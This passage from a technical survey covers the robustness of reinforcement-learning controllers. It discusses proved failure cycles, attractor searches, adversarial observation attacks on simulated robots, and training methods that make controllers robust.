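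A trajectory that repeats forever needs a different argument. Let $g$ be one step of the simulator with the controller included. A cycle of $m$ states $x = (x_0, \dots, x_{m-1})$ exists exactly when $G(x) = 0$, where $G$ stacks the differences $x_1 - g(x_0)$, $x_2 - g(x_1)$ and so on back to $x_0$, with a correction of $2\pi$ for each full turn. Simulation supplies an approximate cycle $\bar x$ and an approximate inverse $A$ of the derivative $DG(\bar x)$. Interval arithmetic then establishes three bounds:

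$$\|A\,G(\bar x)\| \le Y, \qquad \|I - A\,DG(\bar x)\| \le Z_0, \qquad \sup_{\|\delta\| \le r^*} \|A\,(DG(\bar x + \delta) - DG(\bar x))\| \le Z_2.$$

If $Z_0 + Z_2 < 1$ and $Y/(1 - Z_0 - Z_2) \le r^*$, the map $x \mapsto x - A\,G(x)$ is a contraction that sends the ball of radius $r^*$ around $\bar x$ into itself. It therefore has exactly one fixed point in that ball, and that point is a true cycle.

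For Pendulum, the appendix lists 119 proved cycles and 142 proved long-lasting bad trajectories, all for formula controllers. The problem is less serious than these totals suggest. Only five of the cycles occur in the simulator used for training, and the other 114 need a changed step or integration rule. The rod reaches upright rest within 1,000 steps in 124 of the 142 trajectories. Many of those start almost exactly at the hanging position, where the formulas command nearly zero torque and the rod takes several seconds to get moving. The worst score, −9,869.6 for a nine-operation formula, is exactly $-1{,}000\pi^2$, the score of a rod that hangs still for the whole run. A random start would practically never reproduce it.

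Some of the other failures are more serious. With one seven-operation formula, the rod gets stuck about 24° from the bottom. The controller pushes it straight towards upright at full torque, which exactly balances gravity at that angle. Small movements don't change the command because the torque is already at its limit, so the rod wobbles in place. By the paper's equations, this happens from roughly 0.6% of Pendulum's standard starting states. It would lower the average return by about 8 points, which is within the sampling error of a 100-episode average.

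On swing-up, the appendix lists 120 proved bad trajectories for the formulas and the small network, and the cart leaves the track in all of them. Cyranka and colleagues had switched off the rule that ends an episode when this happens and added a penalty for speed, so the largest penalties, in the millions, mostly reflect the cart's speed after it leaves the track. (One theorem also states penalties ten times as large as those in the appendix.) They also found bad runs for the deep network when they halved the time step, but the intervals widened too quickly for a proof. The four cycles they proved for the deep network are harmless oscillations of at most 3.5° that earn more than 99% of the maximum reward.

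Cyranka and colleagues conclude that robustness increases with the number of parameters. The evidence for this is thin because the small controllers are imitations of the large one, so the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of training method.

### Changing the surroundings instead of the readings

The displaced starts described so far change the state of the controlled object itself. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, leave the agent where it is and rearrange the objects around it once, before the episode starts. They require that the new arrangement could have arisen in ordinary play. The agent's observations remain accurate. They measure the perturbation by counting changes, since a norm such as $\ell_\infty$ would mean little here.

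The test bed is Overcooked, a cooking game in which one policy controls two characters who make and deliver soup. Each unit of perturbation puts an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot, and the attack can use up to three units. The attack records normal games and uses the policy's gradient to estimate how much each possible change would lower the probability of the policy's most likely action. It discards changes that often occur in normal play and combines the most harmful of the rest.

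The defence, Boosted Adversarial Training, has two stages. The first trains the policy by imitation to act in rearranged kitchens much as it did in the normal one, because ordinary retraining on attacked games can fail when the agent earns no reward to learn from. The second continues reinforcement learning on a mixture of normal and rearranged starts. The table averages the scores over the six kitchen layouts, with five agents per method.

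| Training | Normal start | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with extra training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL, designed against small sensor errors | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting states | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Boosted Adversarial Training | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Random changes alone removed 88% of the standard agent's score. With sensor errors, by contrast, random perturbations can do almost no harm even when deliberately chosen ones make the controller fail, as the earlier CartPole example showed. The difference is probably because standard training always starts with empty counters, so nearly any arrangement of objects is unfamiliar. Simply varying the starting states recovered much of the loss, and in two of the six layouts it beat the full defence under attack. RADIAL helped little, which suggests that robustness to small reading errors does not carry over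 to large, correctly observed changes. These results come from one game with discrete states, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for CartPole.

### Searching for unwanted resting places

A controller can also fail by driving the system to the wrong place. An attractor is a state or set of states to which nearby trajectories converge, and a spurious attractor is one away from the goal. In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) look for spurious attractors by simulating many runs from random starts and making a histogram of where the runs end. They add up the heights of the significant peaks outside the goal and divide the sum by the height of the peak at the goal. A second score gives each outside peak less weight if new runs starting there reach the goal.

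They tested one ready-made policy per task. Both scores were 0 for MountainCar and Pendulum and 3.90 for LunarLander, where the unwanted peaks together outweighed the goal almost four to one. The LunarLander result covers only a two-dimensional slice of an eight-dimensional system, because the craft starts at various positions but always with no velocity or tilt. A score of 0 may not rule out the spinning cycles that Cyranka and colleagues proved exist, since runs caught in one would end at different points of the turn and might leave no clear peak in the histogram.

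For Pendulum, Nasir and Zenati go further and derive a numerical bound. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the state reached from $s$ after $T$ steps, and let $J$ be its derivative. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{T} \ln \|J(s)\|$$

is the average rate at which two neighbouring trajectories separate. If $\sigma$ is at most $\sigma_{\max}$ throughout a convex region, two trajectories that start there a distance $\delta$ apart are at most $e^{\sigma_{\max}T}\delta$ apart after $T$ steps. Within a radius of 1.60 around upright rest they found $\sigma_{\max} \approx 0.7158$ for $T = 20$. To keep the final separation below 0.05, the initial one must then be below $0.05\,e^{-14.3}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. As an angle, that is less than two millionths of a degree.

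The inequality is a theorem, but its input is an estimate. Nasir and Zenati approximate $J$ by comparing simulated runs from neighbouring grid points and take the largest value on the grid. The true maximum may lie between grid points, so the paper's "formal guarantee" is not a verified margin. Even with the exact maximum, the bound would cover only a single displacement and the separation at step 20. It would not show that the rod stays up afterwards or that the controller tolerates an error in every reading.

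The value itself also looks wrong, because it implies that small differences grow 1.6 million-fold in one second. Given Pendulum's speed limit, simulated runs could show such growth only if they started about 0.00002 apart, and a grid that fine would need some 20 billion points. The exponent may be a rate per second, which the bound then multiplies by 20 steps. In that case, differences only double in that second, and the tolerable displacement is about 0.024, nearly a million times larger.

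### CartPole under changes at test time

Recent CartPole experiments often train controllers in the normal simulator and change the system only for the test. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) replace a share of the actions with random ones, weaken the push on the cart, or change the length of the pole. The controller always reads the true state. The researchers average results over 20 episodes for each of three training runs.

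Ghosh and colleagues' method plans for the worst dynamics within a set distance of those it observes. With pole lengths from 25% to 200% of normal, it stayed near the 500-step cap, while the best non-robust method scored between about 330 and 480. When they weakened the push by 40% to 80%, their method scored roughly 150 to 400, and a standard Q-learning network stayed below about 260. Because of the cap, the pole-length result shows that the pole stayed up for about ten seconds, but not how close it came to falling. They also use different robustness settings for different disturbances. They say they chose these by performance in the normal simulator, but that criterion would give the same setting each time, so the test results probably influenced the choice. Their confidence intervals pool episodes and training runs, and so understate the uncertainty about the method's performance.

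Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the largest violation in an episode instead of the average. On a CartPole variant with continuous force, the cost is the cart's distance from the centre whenever that exceeds 1, and 10 if the episode ends before step 450. They trained with small random changes in gravity (standard deviation 0.5) and tested with larger ones (2.0). Their controller had a peak cost of zero in the test, so the cart stayed within 1 unit of the centre and the pole stayed up for at least 450 steps. A method that limits total cost rather than peak cost broke the constraint. The limit was loose, since a permitted peak cost of 2 lets the cart travel twice as far from the centre as the stated safe region extends.

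### What random tests can establish

A random test estimates how often a controller fails when starting states and errors come from a particular distribution. If $n$ independent episodes produce no failure, the failure probability is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Running 100 episodes without a failure therefore supports a failure rate below 3%, and supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million episodes without a failure. A test of 100 random starts would have a 55% chance of missing the Pendulum trap that covers 0.6% of starting states.

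The estimate also holds only for the distribution tested. A controller may fail at a very different rate when a small bias shifts every reading in the same direction than when the readings have independent noise of the same size.

A failure under bounded noise puts an upper limit on the true margin, but no number of trials without a failure can establish a lower limit, because an unsampled sequence of errors may still make the pole fall.

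## Tests with an adversary choosing the perturbation

An adversarial test searches for the errors that do the most damage, instead of sampling errors at random. Researchers use approximate searches because solving the worst-case Bellman equation is rarely practical. Most published results come from simulated walking robots rewarded mainly for moving forward.

### From one gradient step to a trained adversary

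The cheapest search takes a single step along a gradient. The tester picks a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that is high when the controller does something undesirable, such as abandoning its usual action, and computes how the loss changes with each variable in the reading. The false reading is then

$$\hat s = s + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_s \mathcal{L}(s)).$$

A single-step gradient attack moves every variable by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The tester needs the network's weights to compute the gradient. This step would find the worst error in the box if the loss were linear in the reading, but a network's output is nonlinear, so the slope at the true state may not hold further away. Taking several smaller steps, and moving the reading back into the box whenever it leaves, usually finds a worse error, though the search can still stop at a local maximum.

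Zhang and colleagues (2020) used ten such steps, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level, to cut a standard Q-learning controller's score on the video game Pong from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. On Freeway the score fell from 34 to 0. These attacks only try to change the controller's action, which is not always harmful. For example, a single wrong push does no harm when the pole in CartPole is near upright.

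Critic-guided search uses a critic, a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, to estimate the harm a false reading would do. It looks for the reading $\hat s$ that minimises $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$, the estimated return when the controller acts on $\hat s$ but the true state is $s$. The tester needs the weights of both the controller and the critic, and the search fails if the critic is inaccurate. Even an exact critic for the unattacked controller would not give the strongest attack, because it estimates the return with correct readings from the next step on, while the strongest adversary also plans for the errors it will add later.

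Some training algorithms don't produce a suitable critic. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for training controllers with continuous actions, learns only the value $V(s)$ of each state. Testers have therefore searched for the reading with the lowest $V(\hat s)$. This search finds a state that looks bad but may not trigger a bad action. If a CartPole reading exaggerates the pole's lean to the right, the state looks worse, but the controller still correctly pushes the cart to the right.

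The maximal action difference attack needs no critic. It looks for the reading that changes the action most:

$$\max_{\hat s \in B_\varepsilon(s)} \;(\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s))^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)),$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the controller's average action and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the random noise it adds to its actions. At $\hat s = s$ the difference is zero and so is its gradient, so an ordinary gradient search would never leave the starting point. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to each step to get it moving. The tester needs only the controller's weights, but the largest change of action may not be the most harmful one.

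Robust Sarsa, which Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced, returns to critic-guided search but fits a new critic to the finished controller. (Sarsa is a standard algorithm for learning action values from recorded runs.) The tester runs the controller without attack and minimises

$$\sum_i \bigl[r_i + \gamma Q(s_i',a_i') - Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \in B(a_i)} \bigl[Q(s_i,\hat a) - Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr]^2 .$$

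The first sum makes each estimate agree with the reward received plus the estimate at the next step. The second penalises estimates that jump when the action changes slightly, because such jumps send the search in the wrong direction. On the one-legged robot Hopper, adding the penalty made the attack stronger, lowering the controller's return from 2,757 to 779. On the simulated humanoid it made the attack weaker, raising the return from 716 to 1,036. The tester needs the controller's weights and recorded runs, but not the critic from training. The new critic still estimates returns as if all readings after the present step were correct, so the attack can miss a sequence of errors that does harm only in combination.

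Zhang and colleagues (2021) used the equivalence between attacking and reinforcement learning to train a second network as the adversary. It receives the true state and outputs an error, which is clipped to the box. The adversary can plan ahead, and the tester only has to be able to run the controller. However, training can settle on a poor adversary, so they trained 100 to 200 per controller with different settings and reported the strongest. Even so, Robust Sarsa was a stronger attack on one PPO controller for the two-legged robot Walker2d, reducing its return to 1,259, compared with 1,523 under the best learned adversary.

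### Results on controllers without robust training

Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied all of these methods except the single gradient step to ordinary PPO controllers. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. The perturbation budgets apply to normalised states.

| Robot | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Critic | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
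| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The returns on the last two robots were negative because the learned adversary made them run backwards. Under Robust Sarsa, these robots mostly stopped moving and kept a small positive return.

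The 2020 experiments show an even larger gap between random errors and errors chosen by an adversary. A PPO controller for Walker2d earned a return of about 4,620 without perturbation, 4,480 under random noise at budget 0.05 and 914 under the Robust Sarsa attack. Noise reduced the return by 3%, and Robust Sarsa reduced it by 80%. The critic attack, which uses $V(\hat s)$, was weaker than random noise, with a return of 4,589.

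Noise reduced the 2021 Walker2d controller's return by 33%, so ordinary controllers for the same robot can differ greatly in their sensitivity to noise. Details of the test may matter too. Both papers list a Hopper controller with a natural return of 3,167 and the same spread, so it is probably the same controller. Under random noise at the same budget, however, the return was 2,915 in one paper and 2,101 in the other. With 50 episodes each, that gap is more than five standard errors.

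Which attack lowers the return more also varies. For one Ant controller trained with another algorithm, the 2020 paper reports a return of 180 under the action-difference attack and 336 under Robust Sarsa.

### Why random noise understates the worst case

Much of the gap arises because independent random errors partly cancel, while an adversary can choose the sign of every error so that their effects add up. Suppose that small reading errors $\delta_i$, each at most $\varepsilon$ in size, change a motor command by $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the command's sensitivity to variable $i$. An adversary can then change the command by $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$, whereas independent errors drawn uniformly from $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$ typically change it by $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2/3}$. If the command is equally sensitive to all $d$ variables, the adversary's effect is $\sqrt{3d}$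 times larger. This ratio is about 3.5 for CartPole's four variables, 7 for Walker2d's 17 and 18 for Ant's 111.

Independent errors partly cancel over time, which widens the gap. The sum of $T$ independent errors grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, while an adversary can push in the same direction at every step, so its effects grow in proportion to $T$. Over 50 steps, this widens the gap by another factor of about 7. Feedback corrects some of the drift in both cases, so these factors are only a rough guide, but they suggest that noise tests become less informative about the worst case as the number of sensors grows.

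### A score depends on the strongest test

Zhang and colleagues (2020) also attacked an InvertedPendulum controller. At a budget of 0.3 standard deviations, the controller kept its full return of 1,000 under random noise, the critic attack, the action-difference attack and a hybrid of the action-difference attack with Robust Sarsa. Robust Sarsa alone made the pole fall after about 92 steps. A tester who ran only the first four tests would have reported that the controller was perfectly robust. The hybrid failed even though it used the same kind of critic as Robust Sarsa, so a combined attack can be weaker than one of its components.

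A weak test can also rank controllers wrongly. Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared two HalfCheetah controllers trained without any defence, one memoryless and one with a recurrent network that remembers earlier readings. Under Robust Sarsa, the weaker attack, the controller with memory looked far more robust, with a return of 2,899 compared with 489 for the memoryless one. Under the learned adversary, it did slightly worse, with a return of −886 compared with −660.

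Even the strongest attack within a box tests only errors inside that box. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, changed video game images in simple ways that did not depend on the controller, such as shifting, rotating or brightening them. Shifting the BankHeist screen by one pixel in each direction reduced performance by 98%, as much as an optimised attack did. On JamesBond, changing the brightness and contrast reduced it by 91%, compared with 45% for the optimised attack. The optimised attack was not a true worst case, since it was designed to find the smallest change that would alter the action, not the change that would reduce reward the most. The shift also lies outside the usual small box, because pixels at the edge of an object can change by far more than one brightness level. A controller could therefore pass every test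 at budget 1/255 and still fail when the image shifts by a pixel.

### Attacks that keep the task solvable

A fixed perturbation budget allows equally large errors in every state, although some states leave much less room for error. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground an agent can recover from a badly wrong reading, but on the bridge the same error may make crossing impossible for any controller. If so, a low score at that budget reflects the difficulty of the task more than the quality of the controller.

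Their attacks limit the harm instead of only the size of the error. Let $Q_0$ be the best value achievable without attack, $Q_w$ the best achievable under the worst allowed attack, and $Q_\xi$ the best achievable under attack $\xi$ by a controller adapted to it. The attack preserves a fraction $\alpha$ of the reward if, for every state and action,

$$Q_\xi(s,a) \ge Q_w(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[Q_0(s,a) - Q_w(s,a)\bigr].$$

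If the best value is 100 without attack and 20 under the worst attack, then $\alpha = 0.6$ requires that an adapted controller still be able to earn 68.

Computing these optimal values is infeasible for a large task, so the practical version estimates the return of a reference policy instead. It chooses the direction of the error with one critic-guided gradient step, then picks the largest of 40 candidate sizes that meets the estimated limit. Schott and colleagues tested it on HalfCheetah with errors of Euclidean length at most 0.3. As they lowered $\alpha$, the average error grew and the return fell, as intended. Since the limit depends on a learned estimate for one policy, the method doesn't guarantee that the task stays solvable.

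The Euclidean limit is also stricter than a box limit of the same radius. If all 17 readings err equally, each can be wrong by only $0.3/\sqrt{17}$, or about 0.07. These attacks are deliberately weaker than the worst case and serve mainly to train controllers, so surviving them is weak evidence about the true margin.

### Controllers that plan with a learned model

Some controllers learn a world model, a network that predicts how the system will evolve, and use its predictions to improve their actions. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for four such controllers, all variants of a design called Dreamer. It covers 20 simulated tasks with camera images as input, including balancing and swinging up a pole on a cart. A Dreamer controller compresses each image into an internal state and carries part of that state forward as memory, so one false image can directly affect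 later decisions.

The benchmark includes five attack objectives. Two target the action, one by changing its distribution and the other by making it more random. A third lowers the critic's value estimate, a fourth moves the internal state away from its correct value, and a fifth increases the disagreement between the internal state inferred from the image and the one the model predicted. Each attack takes either one gradient step or ten. The score is the area under the curve of return against budget, scaled so that 1 means a perfect return at every budget.

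On the ten tasks that include the two pole tasks, R2-Dreamer was the most robust controller on average. It scored 0.82 under random noise and between 0.35 and 0.42 under the five attacks. Across the 80 combinations of controller and task, the attack that aimed to lower the value estimate did the most damage in 32, and the one that aimed to make actions more random did the most in 28. Testing with only the first of these would have missed the strongest of the five attacks in 60% of combinations. The two attacks on the internal state were strongest in just eight combinations, although they often came close to the others.

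Lowering the value estimate worked surprisingly well, given that Zhang and colleagues (2020) found a similar attack through $V(\hat s)$ weak against PPO. The attack may work better on Dreamer because its controller and critic take the same internal state as input, so an image that corrupts one may corrupt the other.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) also varied the timing of the attack on four tasks. The scores below are for R2-Dreamer when the attack lowers the value estimate.

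| Images attacked | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 0.68 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.74 |
| Every second image | 0.68 |
| Every fourth image | 0.89 |
| Every sixth image | 0.94 |

The researchers attribute the greater harm of early attacks to errors that persist in the controller's memory. But early attacks would also do more harm to a controller without memory, because a robot that falls early loses more reward. The experiment did not include a memoryless controller, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

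The benchmark does not include an adversary trained by reinforcement learning, which was the strongest method in most of the 2021 tests, so its scores may overstate robustness. The budgets are also large, reaching 0.12 in the timing experiment. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 31 brightness levels, compared with one in the Pong test.

### Attacks on safety-trained robot controllers

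Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost, such as the number of steps spent speeding, below a limit. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who tries to raise that cost by adding a bounded error to every observation. The attacker cannot query the controller or access its weights, gradients or critic. The attacker's only information about the controller is 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, but the attacker can also practise beforehand in a matching environment.

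Safety cost rose steeply at the largest budget shown for each of five simulated driving and drone tasks, but return sometimes barely changed. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the average cost per episode rose from 0.01 to 11.93, while return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. On a drone task, raising the budget increased cost from 8.7 to 256 but also increased return from 829 to 964, which would have looked like an improvement if only return had been measured.

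Total cost can also mislead when episodes end early. On another drone task, the cost per step nearly tripled as the adversary's budget grew from 0.01 to 0.20, but total cost fell at the larger budgets. The share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, so the drone had less time to accumulate violations.

The attack did more harm than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget. In the other three, all at small or medium budgets, random noise did at least as much harm. A careful test should therefore also include random noise, since a search guided by an inaccurate model can push the readings in harmless directions.

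Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs. It stayed on the track in all five runs with random errors of the same maximum size and in all 20 runs without attack. Five random runs are few, but if the two kinds of error were equally harmful, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times. The researchers changed the processed observations inside the control software and did not try to fool the camera, so the result applies to an attacker who has already broken into the perception system.

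### Why an attack bounds the true margin only from above

As with random tests, finding a failure sets an upper limit on the true margin, but finding none does not set a lower limit. On InvertedPendulum, Robust Sarsa found a failure that puts the true margin below 0.3 standard deviations. The four tests that found no failure set no limit in either direction.

The same asymmetry applies to returns. The worst-case return is the minimum over all allowed adversaries, so the expected return under any particular adversary is at least as high. A measured average can still fall slightly below the worst case because of sampling error. The learned adversary's return on Walker2d has a standard deviation of 516 over 50 episodes, which gives a standard error of 73. If 150 equally strong adversaries each had that standard error, the lowest measured average would typically be about 190 below the true expected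 return. Testing the chosen adversary again on new episodes would remove this bias.

Most published attack studies fix one budget and report the average return, so they don't measure a failure threshold. To find a threshold, a tester has to define failure and repeat the attack at smaller and smaller budgets. On CartPole, researchers have compared attacks with the proved minimum harmful budget, which shows how far above that minimum an attack's threshold lies.

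Even for a single decision, gradient search gives only a lower limit on how much a perturbed reading can change the action, since the largest possible change is at least as large as the one it finds. Zhang and colleagues (2020) also compute an upper limit with a convex relaxation, which replaces the network's nonlinear functions with simpler bounds that contain them. A proof of robustness needs the upper limit because that limit holds for every reading in the box, including those that no search has tried.

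## Experiments with training for robustness

The obvious defense against an attack is to expose the controller to it during training. This works reasonably well in image classification, because a slightly altered picture of a cat keeps the label "cat" and the network can learn from it. A controller has no labels and has to discover good actions by trial and error, and an attack that makes a robot fall early also cuts short the experience the controller would learn from.

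### Attacked observations in ordinary training

Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained PPO controllers while falsifying the readings at half or all of the training steps. On Hopper, the return without an adversary was 3,168 after ordinary training, 174 after training with attacks on half the steps, and 6 after training with attacks on every step. Under the strongest attack, the controller trained with attacks on half the steps earned 42, compared with 733 for the one trained ordinarily.

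Such a severe collapse isn't inevitable. Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment, training 21 Hopper controllers and reporting the one with median robustness. It kept a natural return of 2,755, but its return under the strongest attack was 291, compared with 636 after ordinary training. The same method helped on HalfCheetah, raising the return under attack from −660 to 447. One likely reason for the poor results is that training used the critic attack, which is too weak to give the controller much practice against errors that matter.

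A more basic obstacle is that Q-learning updates its value estimates from the reward and the best estimated value at the next state, regardless of which rule chose the action. If the updates use the true states, attacks during training change only which states the controller visits. With $\gamma < 1$ and enough visits to every state and action, a table of values still converges to the ordinary optimal values, which may be just as easy to exploit. Venkatesh and colleagues tested this by continuing to train standard CartPole networks on attacked data with the ordinary update. The average clean return fell from 500 to 418, and the return under uniform noise fell from 291 to 131. In 500 training runs on a small grid, the same method performed about as well under attack as standard Q-learning.

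### Penalising sensitive actions

Zhang and colleagues (2020) get better results by leaving the readings alone and adding a penalty to the training objective. Their starting point is the bound on lost value, which grows with $D$, the largest change in action probabilities that a false reading can cause. Because $D$ is hard to compute for most controllers, they replace it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, using the inequality $D \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For a controller that adds Gaussian noise with fixed covariance $\Sigma$ to an average action $\mu_\theta(s)$, the penalty becomes

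$$R(\theta) = \frac12 \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} (\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s))^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and the sum covers states visited during training. A weight $\kappa$ sets how much the penalty counts against the reward. This smoothness regulariser makes the controller's action nearly constant within each box. The bound requires a limit on the change at every state, however, so a small penalty on visited states doesn't give a guarantee for the others.

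For deterministic controllers, the penalty is the largest distance between the action chosen from the true state and the action chosen from any allowed perturbed reading. For Q-learning, the penalty reaches its minimum only when the Q-value of the action chosen from the true state exceeds that of every alternative by at least a fixed margin at every allowed reading.

Each training step has to solve the inner maximisation for every state in the batch. The first solver is the noisy gradient search from the action-difference attack, which may miss the worst reading and underestimate the penalty. The second is a convex relaxation, which gives an upper limit. For the same network,

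$$R_{\text{search}} \le R \le R_{\text{relaxation}}.$$

Lowering the upper limit, unlike lowering the search result, therefore guarantees a limit on the true penalty at the sampled states. However, the relaxation also penalises changes that no allowed reading can produce.

The table gives the return under the strongest of five attacks for controllers trained with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a method for continuous actions that adds no noise to the actions at test time. Each entry is the return of the median controller from 11 training runs. Reacher is a two-joint arm that moves its tip to a target, and its returns are negative even without an attack.

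| Task | Budget | Plain DDPG | Penalty, gradient search | Penalty, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 0.3 | 92 | 423 | 1,000 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 606 | 1,609 | 1,202 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 790 | 1,210 | 1,986 |
| Ant | 0.2 | 142 | 2,007 | 1,820 |
| Reacher | 1.5 | −27.9 | −12.1 | −12.4 |

On InvertedPendulum, all three controllers earned the full return of 1,000 without attack, but only the one trained with convex relaxation kept it under attack. None of the attacks made its pole fall, which is strong evidence from testing, but not proof, that its true margin exceeds 0.3. Gradient search, however, gave higher returns under attack on Hopper and Ant, and on all three robots that Zhang and colleagues trained with PPO. Convex relaxation led on Walker2d, but that lead is uncertain because the standard deviation of its return was 1,993.

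With PPO on the simulated humanoid, the penalty with gradient search raised the return under attack from 884 to 6,074 and the natural return from 5,271 to 6,624. Scores under attack depend on the attacks available at the time. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, later tested a Walker2d controller trained with the same penalty. It earned 3,356 against a learned adversary but only 997 against a newer attack, in which a trained adversary chooses a direction and a gradient step follows it.

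### Training against a learning adversary

The smoothness regulariser addresses errors in the network's function, but a policy can be fragile even when a table stores it exactly. Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced alternating training with a learned adversary to correct the policy itself. The method updates the controller with PPO on attacked episodes while holding the adversary fixed, then updates the adversary while holding the controller fixed, and repeats. Since the adversary plans ahead and keeps adapting, the controller has to learn routes and movements that leave room for error.

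Zhang and colleagues also trained controllers with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries information from step to step, because memory can help a controller infer the true state when a reading is false. The table gives the natural return, followed by the lowest return under six types of attack, for the controller with median robustness among 21.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
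|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Ordinary PPO with LSTM | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| Smoothness regulariser | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| Alternating | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| Alternating with LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
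| Alternating with LSTM and regulariser | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Giving the controller memory made little difference under attack when it trained without an adversary. Combined with alternating training, memory improved both the natural return and the return under attack on all four robots. Adding the smoothness regulariser helped most on Ant, whose 111 sensor readings give the adversary many ways to exploit the network. On Hopper, the regulariser alone did not match the alternating method at any setting of its weight $\kappa$, and the largest setting cut the natural return to 1,436.

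On HalfCheetah, alternating training with an LSTM lowered the natural return by 19%, from 7,117 to 5,766. With the regulariser, the return was 6,157. Most of the loss seems to come from the LSTM rather than the adversary, because a controller with an LSTM reached only 5,609 after ordinary training. The effect of alternating training is clearer for memoryless controllers, whose return dropped from 7,117 to 5,417.

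The recurrent controllers' returns under attack may overstate their robustness. The theorem behind the learned adversary covers memoryless controllers, and a controller with memory may have weaknesses that an adversary can exploit only by tracking that memory. Venkatesh and colleagues measured such an effect on a small grid, where one controller with memory averaged a return of −159 against attackers that observed only its true position, but −435 against attackers that also observed its set of possible positions.

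### Training on whole sets of readings

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the search for a bad reading with a calculation on all allowed readings at once. They represent the box around a state as a zonotope, a shape given by a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$ of directions:

$$\{c + G\beta : \text{every entry of } \beta \text{ lies between } -1 \text{ and } 1\}.$$

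A linear layer with weights $W$ and offset $b$ maps a zonotope with centre $c$ and directions $G$ exactly to one with centre $Wc+b$ and directions $WG$. At each nonlinear layer, the method replaces the nonlinear function with a straight line and enlarges the set enough to cover the difference. The final set contains every action the controller could take in response to any allowed reading.

The method builds on DDPG. The controller carries out the action at the centre of the set, so no attack ever enters the training episodes. The update moves this central action towards a higher estimated return, and at the same time shrinks the set by penalising the logarithm of its width. In one variant, the critic also works on sets, with the loss

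$$\frac12 (c_Q - y)^2 + \frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\ln d_Q,$$

where $c_Q$ and $d_Q$ are the centre and width of its set of estimates, $y$ is the usual training target and $\eta$ is a weight. Because of the logarithm, halving the width brings the same benefit however narrow the set already is. The logarithm also has no lower limit, so a large weight can favour a controller that barely responds to its readings. In the experiments, very large weights on the action penalty slowed or prevented convergence.

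This training makes proofs easier in two ways. It reduces the real variation in the actions, and it favours networks for which the enclosing sets are less exaggerated. Wendl and colleagues tested the effect on two simulated quadrotor drones, one moving only vertically, as well as an inverted pendulum and a vehicle that has to avoid an obstacle. They computed a proven lower limit on the return under all allowed errors, and obtained useful limits at budgets up to nine times as large as for controllers trained by other methods. On the obstacle task, they timed four verification programs:

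| Program | Standard controller | Set-based controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | No proof | 4 s |
| NNV | No proof | 1,903 s |

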